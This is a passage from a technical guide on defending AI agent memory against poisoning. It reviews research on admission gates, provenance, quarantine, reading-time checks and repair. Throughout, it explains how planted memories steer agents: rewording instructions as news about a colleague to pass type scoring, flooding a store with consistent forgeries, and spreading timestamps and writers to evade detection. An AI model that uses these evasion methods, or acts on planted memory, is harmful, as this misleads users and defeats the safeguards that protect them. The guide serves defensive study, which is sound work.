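  "source_class": "reviewed repository file",
  "evidence": "Tests failed with Redis stopped, passed with it running",
  "session": "318",
  "expires": "when conftest.py changes, at the latest 2027-03-01"
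}
```

If a candidate entry is missing a field, a program can reject it without calling a language model. The scope keeps the agent from applying the entry to another project, and the expiry limits how long an undetected error can do harm.

The program around the model should fill in the source and its trust label. If the model fills them in, instructions on a web page can lead it to name the user as the source. The label also has to reflect how the text arrived. A prompt filled in by a link, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, needs a different label from one the user typed.

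Summaries need a label too. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) proposes a strict rule under which, once a model has read untrusted content, the program marks everything the model then writes as untrusted, and the model can't remove the mark. A summary of nine user messages and one web page is therefore marked untrusted. Under this rule, almost all the candidate entries from an agent that browses all day would be untrusted. A system could reduce that number by extracting each entry in a fresh context that contains only one source.

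The gate also has to cover every route into memory. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists four: user input, tool output, messages from other agents, and the consolidation step that merges or summarises older records. Other programs can be a fifth route, as in Cisco's attack on Claude Code. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), Anthropic closed the reported path by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives a planted memory less authority but doesn't stop another program from writing one, which requires access controls on the memory files themselves.

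### Conflicts and quarantine

If a candidate entry contradicts an existing one, at least one of them is wrong or out of date, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Always keeping the newest entry lets an attacker overwrite any fact, while always keeping the oldest prevents the agent from learning, for example, that a meeting has moved.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give examples of both kinds of update. In one, a company's facilities team announces a new room for a daily meeting. In the other, an attacker claims by email that a colleague has a new address. A sensible rule is to replace an entry automatically only if the new source has authority over the subject, which would let the facilities team change the room but stop an outsider from changing a colleague's address. The gate should quarantine other conflicting updates and leave the old entry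 in place, perhaps with a warning.

A quarantined entry needs enough context for someone to judge it. AWS recommends keeping the agent's ID, the session, the time and the source. The entry also needs a deadline, after which the system rejects it. Otherwise the queue will keep growing, as it did in Zhang's software factory. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, warns in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* that attackers may also flood reviewers with requests until the reviewers approve them without much thought.

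### Different evidence for facts, task records and procedures

| Kind of entry | Evidence to require before storing it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A source that the checker can open, and the passage that supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| Record of a past task | A result from outside the agent, such as a test report or a user's confirmation | Whether the record is a good example for other tasks |
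| Procedure | A review of its text and code, and a run in a sandbox | How it behaves on inputs that nobody tried |

For a fact, the checker compares the claim with the cited passage. This would have caught the rule about the lamp. But a planted claim will pass if it cites the attacker's own document, so the trust label still matters.

The system should offer a task record to the agent as an example to imitate only if an outside result shows that the task succeeded. An error-free run is not evidence of success, as the hospital agent's query showed. The agent's own opinion isn't enough either, and an untrained language model was a poor judge in the AgentDriver experiments. If there is no outside result, the system can still keep the record for later investigation.

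Procedures need the most care because the agent carries them out. The best-known early rule for storing them comes from Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. Voyager wrote each skill as a program, ran it in the game and revised it after errors. It added the program to its library only when a language model judged the task complete.

This rule excludes programs that have never worked. But one success shows only that a model judged the program to have worked once, from one starting position. The program may depend on items the character happened to be carrying, or its description may overstate what the code does. Voyager also faced no attackers. The planted pipeline step from the previous section would pass the same test, because fetching the configuration from the attacker's address does complete the task.

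A stricter check runs the procedure on a new task in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't affect real systems. OWASP recommends a container with no access to sensitive resources or the wider network, limits on computing resources, and a reset after each run. There, the planted step fails, and the log records the address it tried to reach. The test would still miss a step that runs only at the end of the month, so someone should also read the procedure. OWASP recommends version control and peer review for prompts, scripts and memory definitions, as for code.

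Approval should cover one exact version of an entry. HERMES, for example, revises its skills after use, and a revision could add a step that nobody has reviewed. The system can store a fingerprint of the approved files and send the skill back for review whenever the fingerprint changes.

### What genuine entries do to an attack

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attack depends on what is already in memory, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary queries, against a health records agent whose users share one memory. They planted prompts with the claim that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The attack succeeded if a later, harmless question about the first patient returned the second patient's data.

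| Genuine entries at the start | Planted prompts | Entries retrieved | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine entries made most attacks fail, and doubling the number of planted prompts did not help the attacker. This is probably because the agent retrieved entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A planted entry contains a second patient number and a sentence about the move, so it is less similar to a plain question about the first patient than a genuine question is. Extra copies of the planted entry have the same disadvantage.

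Retrieving more entries brought the planted ones back into the results. The store held six genuine and four planted entries, so retrieving ten may have returned all of them.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory could hold millions of records. Their test is too narrow to support this, because it covered one pair of patients, and two of the six genuine entries were about the targeted patient. A patient with no earlier entries might have little protection, however large the memory is.

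The planted text was also poorly matched to the victim's question. Torres and colleagues, by contrast, gave their agents memories from a simulated working week and then sent malicious emails worded to resemble likely requests. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the planted memory in about 94% of cases. Genuine entries therefore can't be the main defence, although the conflict check can still use them for comparison.

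### Trust scores that block everything or the wrong things

Sunil and colleagues also tested a gate that gave each candidate a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model assessed whether the agent's code was safe and relevant. The score also depended on whether the answer was correct, whether the code contained dangerous operations, and whether the text matched known attack phrases, such as an instruction to use one patient in place of another. The gate stored only entries with a high score.

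They ran 101 malicious queries against this gate with each of two models. The same model served as agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that reached the gate | 23 | 151 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Malicious entries among those stored | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of stored entries | – | All 1.0 |
| Scores of rejected entries | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected every entry, both malicious and harmless. With Gemini, about two thirds of the entries it stored were malicious.

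Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but no threshold would have helped in the Gemini run. Every stored entry scored 1.0 and every rejected one scored at most 0.4, so any threshold between those values gives the same result. A filter that reused the scores at retrieval would have kept all 54 malicious entries. For GPT-4o-mini, a threshold below 0.4 would have admitted some candidates, but their scores don't show which ones were harmless.

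The gate failed even though it had the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital agent would not have. A correct answer to a question doesn't show that an instruction stored beside it is true. To check a claim that patient data has moved, the gate would have to look up both numbers in the hospital's patient register. Sunil and colleagues suggest this kind of check for future work.

### AM-Sentry and its cost to the agent

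Torres and colleagues developed AM-Sentry, a gate that scores a memory entry's source and type separately. They tested it on an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations, using five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the assistant stored about 98% of planted memories, and about 60% of attacks then changed its behaviour.

Each attack came in two versions, one directive and one descriptive. In one scenario, an outside company wants copies of all client proposals. The directive version orders staff to copy a certain address on every message. The descriptive version says that Mallory has joined the team to handle records and asks staff to keep her informed. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the directive attacks but only 6% of the descriptive ones. The results below are for the descriptive version.

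AM-Sentry has three levels. At the first, a language model decides only whether the information is likely to be useful. At the second, the model scores four properties from 0 to 1: usefulness u, reliability r, how well the origin is known o, and type t. A program then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and admits the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so the second value depends entirely on how the model classifies the content:

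| Type assigned to the untrusted email | t | V | Passes the test on V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1.0 | 0.80 | No |
| Workflow | 0.7 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Contact information | 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Fact | 0.0 | 0.00 | Yes |

An attacker can therefore pass this test by phrasing an instruction as news about a colleague. The other test doesn't reliably stop the email either, because an entry that looks essential (u = 1) reaches U = 0.6 even with a reliability of zero. This fits the measured results, in which the second level still let in at least 71% of the planted memories for every memory system with GPT-5.4-mini, and 70% to 84% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

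The third level uses a seven-point checklist. The gate rejects a candidate outright if the model sees a clear risk that it could redirect messages, leak information or allow unauthorised actions. If the candidate passes, a program combines the other six scores:

F = 0.6 × (s₂ + s₃)/2 + 0.4 × (s₄ + s₅ + s₆ + s₇)/4.

s₂ is high if the entry involves no sensitive data, and s₃ is high if the source is trusted. The last four scores cover whether the entry contradicts other memories, contains commands, can be verified, and has a clear future use. The gate rejects the entry if F is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first model.

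This level let in an average of 15% of planted memories with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. The outright rejection probably accounts for much of the improvement, because the weighted score is lenient. An untrusted entry without sensitive data (s₂ = 1, s₃ = 0) needs an average of only 0.25 on the last four items to pass. Contradicting several existing memories lowers F by at most 0.1. Torres and colleagues don't report results for the checklist without the outright rejection, so the rejection's exact contribution is unknown.

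Adding a screen for retrieved memories lowered the share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour to below 12% on average, or 20% with Llama.

The storage rules reduced the assistant's performance only slightly. Torres and colleagues tested whether it could recall events and carry out tasks after a simulated week of 32 emails and invitations, some of which changed earlier plans. With the memory system A-Mem, the strictest settings lowered the similarity between the assistant's answers and the reference answers by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance seemed to drop more under stricter rules with ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks instead of facts. A checklist designed for facts and messages may not suit task records.

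The test doesn't show how often the gate would reject an honest message from an outsider. A real client could announce a new contact in the same words as the attack, and a gate whose only input is the email can't accept one and reject the other. The office in the test received few such messages, but a sales team might receive them every day. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by hand and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

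### Promotion to trusted memory

Instead of accepting or rejecting each entry immediately, a system can keep two stores. In the defence that Zha and Wang propose, the agent's notes, summaries and tool output go into a candidate store, which the program never loads automatically. A candidate c moves to trusted memory only if it meets five conditions:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

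To be stored, an entry must fit an approved format, come from a permitted source and apply to a permitted area. Its authority (how much it may influence the agent) and its lifetime must each stay within a set limit. The model can propose an entry but can't approve it. The program checks the conditions by fixed rules, so text that influences the model has no direct effect on the decision.

The format is the main defense against hidden commands. It has no field for free-form instructions, tool permissions, executable commands or rules about contacting outsiders, so candidates containing these fail. When the program loads trusted memory, it shows the model only the approved fields, not the original text. The Redis note could pass as a record with the fields "test suite", "required service" and "repository", but a note telling the agent to send its settings to a certain address before each release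 would fail.

None of the five conditions tests whether an entry is true. A note that names the wrong database passes if its format and source are acceptable, so facts still need the evidence check described above. Procedures can't be stored this way and need a separate review.

Zha and Wang report that their full defence, of which promotion is one part, stopped every attack they had demonstrated on one agent framework while ordinary work continued. They do not report how many good candidates it rejected. They acknowledge that structured entries can express less than free-form notes. For example, a lesson about why an approach failed may not fit any approved format. Such notes can stay in the candidate store, where a person can search them.

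### How AWS and OWASP guidance compares with the evidence

AWS recommends three layers of validation before anything enters memory. A schema check rejects wrong types, missing fields and overlong text. A content filter then scans for injection attempts and forbidden topics. Finally, a contextual check tests whether the input fits the current task. Validation blocks clearly harmful inputs and quarantines ambiguous ones.

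The advice to check every route into memory has good support. Unit 42's travel chatbot read the malicious text through a tool and stored it in a summary, so a filter on the user's messages alone would have missed it. AWS recommends running a content filter before an event enters memory and again before consolidation.

The evidence for the content filter is weaker. The email about Mallory can have a valid format and contains no obvious command. The two detectors Torres and colleagues tried caught almost no attacks worded this way. The contextual check might flag the email, but AWS gives no rule for judging what fits a task. None of the three layers compares a claim with an independent source.

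OWASP's guide does include such a comparison. It recommends naming a source for every memory update, limiting lasting memory to trusted sources, checking new knowledge against trusted references, and having other agents or external systems validate changes before they persist. But it doesn't explain how to carry out the checks or report how well they work. Sunil's Gemini run is a reason for caution about validation by other agents, since a second model call is a poor validator if it sees the same text and has nothing else to compare it with. A lookup in the patient register adds information that the first model didn't have.

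OWASP also has an open-source tool, Agent Memory Guard, which screens memory reads and writes. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* lists detectors for injection phrases, secrets, changes to protected entries and unusual sizes. A policy file determines whether the tool allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each finding. These detectors can enforce the first two steps of the procedure, but they don't judge whether a plausible fact is true. Help Net Security also reports that the developers selected the tool's 40 benchmark attacks by hand. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that the tool would catch unfamiliar ones.

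### When nobody knows whether an entry is true

Rotalabs, a company that researches agent memory, objects that all such gates need a source of truth to check whether a memory is correct, and that the lack of one is often the reason for having a memory. Without one, the system must choose between a strict filter that keeps the agent from learning and a loose filter that lets poisoned entries through.

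Some memory entries cannot be checked against an authority, but many of the most dangerous ones can. A hospital can consult its patient register, a company can consult its staff directory, and a developer can stop Redis and see whether the tests still pass. For a preference, a short confirmation question to the user is enough. The gate needs access to these sources, which takes more work to set up than writing a prompt for a judge, but nobody has to know the answer in advance.

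If there is no authority, the gate can still weigh the likely benefit against the likely harm. Let p be the probability that an entry is correct, b the benefit if it is and h the harm if it isn't. Storing the entry pays off on average if p·b > (1 − p)·h, or

p > h / (b + h).

A note about a test setup that saves 5 minutes if it is right and wastes 20 if it is wrong is worth storing if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. If a wrong note about a supplier's bank account could do as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes, and a correct one still saves only 5, the probability has to exceed 99.9%. The gate can therefore apply a low threshold to notes that can do little damage and require an outside check for payments, permissions and addresses. A model's trust score can't be used as the probability that a note is correct until someone has compared it with real outcomes, since Gemini gave 54 malicious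 entries a perfect score.

Recording the source of a claim helps when the claim remains uncertain. For example, the entry "A vendor's email of 15 April describes Mallory as a new colleague" is accurate even if the email is false. The agent can use the entry to answer a question about the email, but it shouldn't add Mallory as a recipient of a message based on the entry alone. The program that controls sending has to enforce this restriction, because labels and warnings worked well on some models and poorly on others in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

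Strict filters don't always hinder learning, and EHRAgent was most accurate with the strictest one. But Sunil's GPT-4o-mini run shows that they can, and that gate would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of attacks. A team should therefore also test its gate on known good entries, including surprising ones and true corrections to old facts, and count how many it rejects or leaves in quarantine.

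## Checking a stored entry before use and removing it when it fails

An admission rule checks an entry only once, using the evidence available when the agent stores it. The note that the API tests need Redis was correct in January, but it becomes wrong if the team replaces Redis with another database in March.

Other entries cause harm only in certain tasks. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which sounds sensible but can cause harm when the inbox contains a phishing email. Only a check made when the entry is read, rather than when it is stored, can take the current task into account.

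The two checks work best together. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system called MilaMem against 360 attacks from MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark described earlier. Without any check, 60% of the agent's answers followed the planted entry. That share fell to 11.39% when a language model screened entries both before storage and after retrieval.

The simplest check at reading time is to prefer the newest entry. According to *StaleBench* (2026), timestamp rules usually put the current fact first if the dates are clean, but they fail on the facts that change most often. They also leave the old version among the retrieved entries, so the model still receives contradictory entries. *STALE* (2026) adds that a model may recognise that a memory is outdated and still not act on the update.

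### How Copilot checks a fact against the code

GitHub considered running a background service to clean up Copilot's memory, but expected it to be complex and expensive. It chose to have the agent check each fact just before using it. GitHub described this design in January 2026 in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Each entry has four fields, shown here with GitHub's example:

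| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping API versions in step |
| Fact | The client library, the server and the documentation must all give the same API version |
| Citations | Line 12 of `constants.ts`, line 8 of `api.go` and line 37 of `api-reference.md` |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs |

The entry then goes through these steps:

1. At the start of a session, the program adds the repository's most recent entries to the prompt.
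2. Before using a fact, the agent opens the cited lines on the current branch.
3. If the lines contradict the fact or no longer exist, the agent stores a corrected version.
4. If they support the fact and it is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date.
5. The system deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days.

Checking stored entries against the current branch also lets Copilot learn from unmerged pull requests. If an agent notes a logging format in an abandoned branch, the check should reject the note wherever the code doesn't use that format.

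GitHub tested the system on real users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For Copilot's code reviews, the share of positive feedback rose from 75% to 77% with memory. Both experiments compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on the citation check.

In a separate test, GitHub planted memory entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents noticed the contradiction in every case and corrected the entries.

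### What the planted facts did not test

Those planted facts were easy to expose because their citations were poor. A more careful attacker would cite real lines that seem to support the claim, and an honest agent can do the same by mistake. In GitHub's example, three lines with the same version number show that the versions match today, but not that they have to. If the match were a coincidence, the entry would probably still pass the check.

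Some entries have no code to cite. GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) that Copilot would also remember personal preferences, such as a preferred commit style. These entries may cite the user's own words, but an old quotation can't show whether the user still wants the same thing. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies.

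The check also depends on the agent following an instruction. According to the documentation, Copilot uses only validated facts, but the January article describes an agent that is "prompted" to verify them. Although the agents followed this prompt consistently in GitHub's tests, they could still skip the check or misread the cited code.

A program can enforce part of the check. The Redis note from the previous section cites `tests/api/conftest.py` at commit `4f2a91c`, so the memory system could run this before loading it:

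```bash
git diff --quiet 4f2a91c HEAD -- tests/api/conftest.py || echo "Recheck"
```

The command prints a warning if the cited file has changed since the agent stored the note. It needs no model call, and the agent can't skip it. But it warns about harmless edits, and it misses changes in other files, such as a new script that starts a different database. After a warning, a model or a test still has to check whether the note is true.

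### Comparing the conclusions that entries lead to

Wei and colleagues propose A-MemGuard, a system that compares the retrieved entries with one another. In most of their experiments, the agent retrieved four entries for each question. The model first works out separately what each entry implies for the current task. A judge model then writes a consensus plan from these lines of reasoning and checks whether each one is consistent with the plan. The system drops any entry whose reasoning is not.

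In the email example, the planted rule might lead the agent to trust the urgent message, while three ordinary records lead it to check the sender. The planted rule is then the outlier, although nothing in its text looks malicious.

A-MemGuard saves the rejected reasoning as lessons in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with those lessons and prompts the agent to revise the plan if it resembles one of them. This is meant to stop the agent from repeating an error that has already been caught.

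Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against the AgentPoison attack on EHRAgent, the health records agent, using two models and two methods of retrieving entries, DPR and REALM. The arrows show the change when they switched A-MemGuard on.

| Model and retrieval method | Planted entry got through retrieval | Attack succeeded | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
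| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

The share of attacks that ultimately succeeded fell by 64% to 94%. Wei and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction of more than 95% in attack success, holds here only for retrieval. Accuracy dropped by about ten points or more in two of the four set-ups, although they call the loss of usefulness minimal. Token use roughly doubled, from about 3,600 to 7,800.

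The method depends on genuine entries outnumbering planted ones, and Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of entries are malicious. Retrieving more entries then helps the defender. With Llama and DPR, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two entries and 4% when it retrieved eight. In the test by Sunil and colleagues, retrieving more entries helped the attacker, because the store held only six genuine ones.

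*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes how an attacker can defeat a check that compares entries with each other, by flooding the store with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus. *MemForm* points out that a single retrieved entry has nothing to be compared with.

A-MemGuard can also reject too many genuine entries. When *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's official code with a newer model, the code flagged between 41% and 48% of the genuine entries retrieved.

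Teams that build their own voting step should compare the answers' verdicts instead of their wording. *SMSR* (2026) shows that planted answers can win a vote on wording even when they are in the minority, because they all repeat one claim while honest answers phrase the same conclusion in different ways.

### Looking for entries planted together

Agreement between planted entries can also give them away. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for retrieved entries that share a writer, a time and a context, such as a session. Their system handles each batch of retrieved entries in three tiers:

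1. A program calculates a score from the entries' metadata and flags the batch if the score is too high. This needs no model call.
2. If the program doesn't flag the batch, a language model estimates for each entry the probability that it is malicious. The system flags the batch if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold set on clean data.
3. The system accepts any batch that passes both tests.

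In one example, the question is whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. Three of the four retrieved entries claim that the answer is yes. They have the same writer and session, and their timestamps are within four seconds of one another. The fourth is an ordinary definition from a wiki. The metadata gives three values:

- **Timing:** 3 of the 6 possible pairs of entries were close together in time, so the value is 3/6 = 0.50.
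- **Writers:** The four entries have two different writers, so the value is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.
- **Context:** Three of the four entries come from one session, so the value is 3/4 = 0.75.

A formula with learned weights combines these into a score of 0.91. The threshold is 0.78, so the program flags the batch.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets. The language-model judge alone caught an average of 38% of poisoned batches, compared with 99% for the full system. The metadata score alone also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing on these attacks. The full system wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean batches.

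MemShield needed 67.8% fewer model calls than a judge that reads every entry, but the reduction depends on how common attacks are. The published algorithm sends every batch that passes the metadata test to the judge. Two thirds of the batches in the evaluation were poisoned, and the metadata test caught nearly all of them without a model call. An agent that rarely meets an attack would avoid very few model calls.

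The system can't catch a single planted entry by its metadata, a case Deshmukh and colleagues exclude. Attackers can also disguise a group of entries. Detection fell to 87% when they spread out the timestamps, 73% when they used different writers, and 47% when they evaded all three signals.

Honest entries can share metadata too. An agent working on one feature may write several notes in the same session, and a later question about that feature will retrieve them together. If only one agent writes to the store, the writer value is the same for every full batch, so it can't help distinguish one batch from another.

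A-MemGuard can catch a single planted entry among several genuine ones, while MemShield needs at least two planted entries that look connected. Many planted entries could get past both systems if they agree with each other, come from different writers and arrive over several weeks.

### What the defences cost when nobody attacks

False alarms matter here, as they do with injection detectors, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured their effect in September 2026 with simple versions of four defences. The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, none of which contained planted text. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

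| Defence | Turns or memories blocked | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases, before storing | 0 of 2,250 | 0% | +0.7 |
| Provenance check, before storing | 0 of 2,250 | 0% | +0.8 |
| Language-model screen, before storing | 9 of 2,250 | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Language-model filter, at reading time | 169 of 7,650 | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 9 of 2,250 turns, and 1.3% of memories at reading time | 4.5% | +4.7 |

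None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the study could have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points are probably not a real benefit. Blocking even one turn changed which memories the system extracted afterwards, and even without blocking, differences between stores could shift accuracy on a single conversation by up to nine points.

The accuracy figures also didn't show how often the reading-time filter was wrong. The filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only 2 had content that justified withholding them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in 3 of those 26 cases a correct answer became wrong.

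The filter checked each memory as a short statement, without the question or the original conversation. It rechecked a memory each time the agent retrieved it, so it could repeat the same mistake. Bhowmik suggested giving the filter the question and the original turn, but did not test this.

The study did not include A-MemGuard or MemShield, so these results don't apply directly to them. The provenance check could not block anything because the conversations had no record of where each turn came from, and the system treated every turn as coming from the user.

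An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for the reading-time filter. About two thirds of that loss came from using a different agent model with the filter than in the baseline. A team measuring a defence should therefore use the same agent model with and without it.

### Hiding or deleting the entry

When an entry fails a check, the system can correct it, hide it or delete it. The same options apply when history-based deletion identifies an entry whose tasks keep failing. Hiding an entry preserves its history, which is useful for finding out what went wrong, but the system has to make sure the entry stays hidden.

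*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by giving them an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software release with one reviewer's approval and the new one did not. Two systems, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its normal filter switched off, returned the old policy even though they had marked it as revoked. Both ranked it above the current policy in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials.

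A filter that excluded revoked entries reduced this to 0 of 1,620 trials. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because the text it received didn't show which policy was outdated.

Deleting an entry can remove good memories along with it. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious entries and then asked agents to repair their memory. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they removed it and kept all the good memories in only 56.1%. The success rate ranged from 21% to 93%, depending on the combination of agent program, memory system and model. A team should save a copy of the store before such a repair and compare the two versions afterwards.

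Suspending entries temporarily is safer than removing them when it isn't clear which one is bad. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a method that lowers the weight of suspect entries and then restores those that prove harmless. On EHRAgent, accuracy was 85.0% with the best restoration setting and 67.4% without restoration.

If the bad source is known, the system can remove everything that came from it. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven recovery procedures using this score:

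recovery = H(share of bad entries removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to return,

where H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. Wiping the whole store scores zero, and so does doing nothing. Removing all entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64. But no automatic procedure could remove a bad instruction inside an otherwise good entry from a trusted source without also losing the good part. A person has to edit such entries.

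### Tracing what came from the entry

A filter for revoked entries can also fail because of error reproduction, in which an error persists after its original entry is gone. Shen and colleagues had agents act on a revoked policy and stored their decisions as new entries. The filter hid the policy but not the decisions, which had no revocation mark. In later tasks, agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. When Graphiti's own process selected what to store, it discarded most of these decisions, and the rate was 8% to 13%.

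Having a second agent review the decision did not help when both agents read the same store. When the first agent had made the unsafe choice, the reviewer made it too in 96.3% of runs. When every agent's reads went through the filter and the store held no earlier unsafe decision, no agent made the unsafe choice.

A system can find what an agent derived from a bad entry only if it records what each entry was based on when the agent writes it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, do this for the results of security checks. In their example, a software library passes because it uses a model that passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Someone later revokes the key. The announcement of this mentions only the key, so a search for the library doesn't find the announcement.

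The Tether system stores the links from library to model and from model to key. Before it shows the agent a passed check, it follows these links through the whole store. If anything it reaches has failed or has a newer version, Tether presents the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

With ordinary memory, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. With Tether, it published 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. These results depend on complete links. When the dependencies came up in a different session from the check, the agent published 9% to 22% of the unsafe items.

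The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when those reasons failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply it to agent memory in general and keep the old text for questions about the past. Without tracing, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, while a real system would have to find them.

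Tracing an entry to its sources also helps defend against attacks. An agent may summarise a malicious web page and store the summary under its own name. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) estimates how strongly each source influenced a new entry. If every link in a chain from an untrusted source to the entry is strong enough, the system treats the entry as untrusted and refuses to use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

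Long chains are harder to follow. In one test, the first link had a strength of 0.9 and each further link had 70% of the previous one's strength, so the fifth had a strength of 0.9 × 0.7^4 ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 detects the first four links but misses the fifth. A lower threshold detects the fifth too, but also marks more harmless entries as untrusted.

### Repairing the results and keeping a record

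Suppose the hospital finds out that its agent has been counting patients by date of admission instead of date of prescription. By now, the agent has copied the error into a second entry, condensed both into a general rule, and used the rule in a script for the monthly report. The team could repair this as follows:

1. Hide the original entry from all agents, but keep its text.
2. List the sessions that read it, then the entries and code that those sessions produced. Repeat this for every affected entry.
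3. Check each result against the patient records or another original source. Correct or delete the wrong ones, and rewrite any summary from the sources that remain.
4. Add a test that fails on the faulty script, then fix the script or revert the change.
5. Rerun the reports that used the script and tell the people who relied on them.

The list in step 2 will include results that don't depend on the error, because an agent can read an entry without using it. *TRACE* (2026) therefore collects possible dependencies broadly and confirms each one before it excludes an entry. In its example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a change of destination can.

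For code, the agent's program can add a line to each commit message for every memory entry the agent read. If the faulty entry has the ID `m-42`, this command finds the affected commits:

```bash
git log --oneline --grep='^Memory-read: m-42$'
```

The lines have to remain in the commit messages after merging, since some teams combine several commits and rewrite their messages. Reverting an old commit can break newer code that depends on it, so the full test suite has to run again afterwards.

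Finally, the system needs a record of the removed claim, or the agent may learn it again from the same web page or from an old task record. The record should contain the claim, the evidence against it, its source and the date. The admission gate can then check whether a new candidate means the same thing as the removed claim, since an exact text match would miss a paraphrase. The record should stay out of ordinary searches, where an agent could mistake the old claim for current information.

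A removed claim can become true again, for example if the team returns to Redis. If a new candidate matches a removed claim but has new evidence, the gate should quarantine it so that someone can check it against the current configuration.

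## Ordering the checks, with a worked example

Every check misses some faults, so most teams need several and have to decide in which order to run them. Take a small online shop whose database stores all amounts in whole cents, so that a payment of $40 appears as 4000. The shop asks an agent for a function that calculates a customer's refund after a $5 return fee. The agent looks at a receipt, sees "$40.00" and concludes that the code works in dollars:

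```python
RETURN_FEE = 5

def refund_amount(paid: int) -> int:
    return max(paid - RETURN_FEE, 0)
```

For the $40 order, the function returns 3995, so the customer gets $39.95 back instead of $35. The agent also proposes a memory entry, "Amounts are in dollars", and cites the receipt template as its source.

### Cheap and certain checks first

If an output has to pass every check and nobody revises it in between, the order of the checks affects only how long checking takes, not which outputs pass. Suppose a linter takes 2 seconds and rejects 5% of changes, a test suite takes 10 minutes and rejects 30%, and a human review takes 30 minutes and rejects 20%. Dividing each check's time by its rejection rate gives an average time per rejection of 40 seconds for the linter, 33 minutes for the tests and 150 minutes for the review.

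If the checks reject changes independently of one another, running them from the lowest of these numbers to the highest takes the least time. For 100 changes, that order takes about 49 hours, including 33 hours of human work. The reverse order takes 63 hours, including 50 hours of human work.

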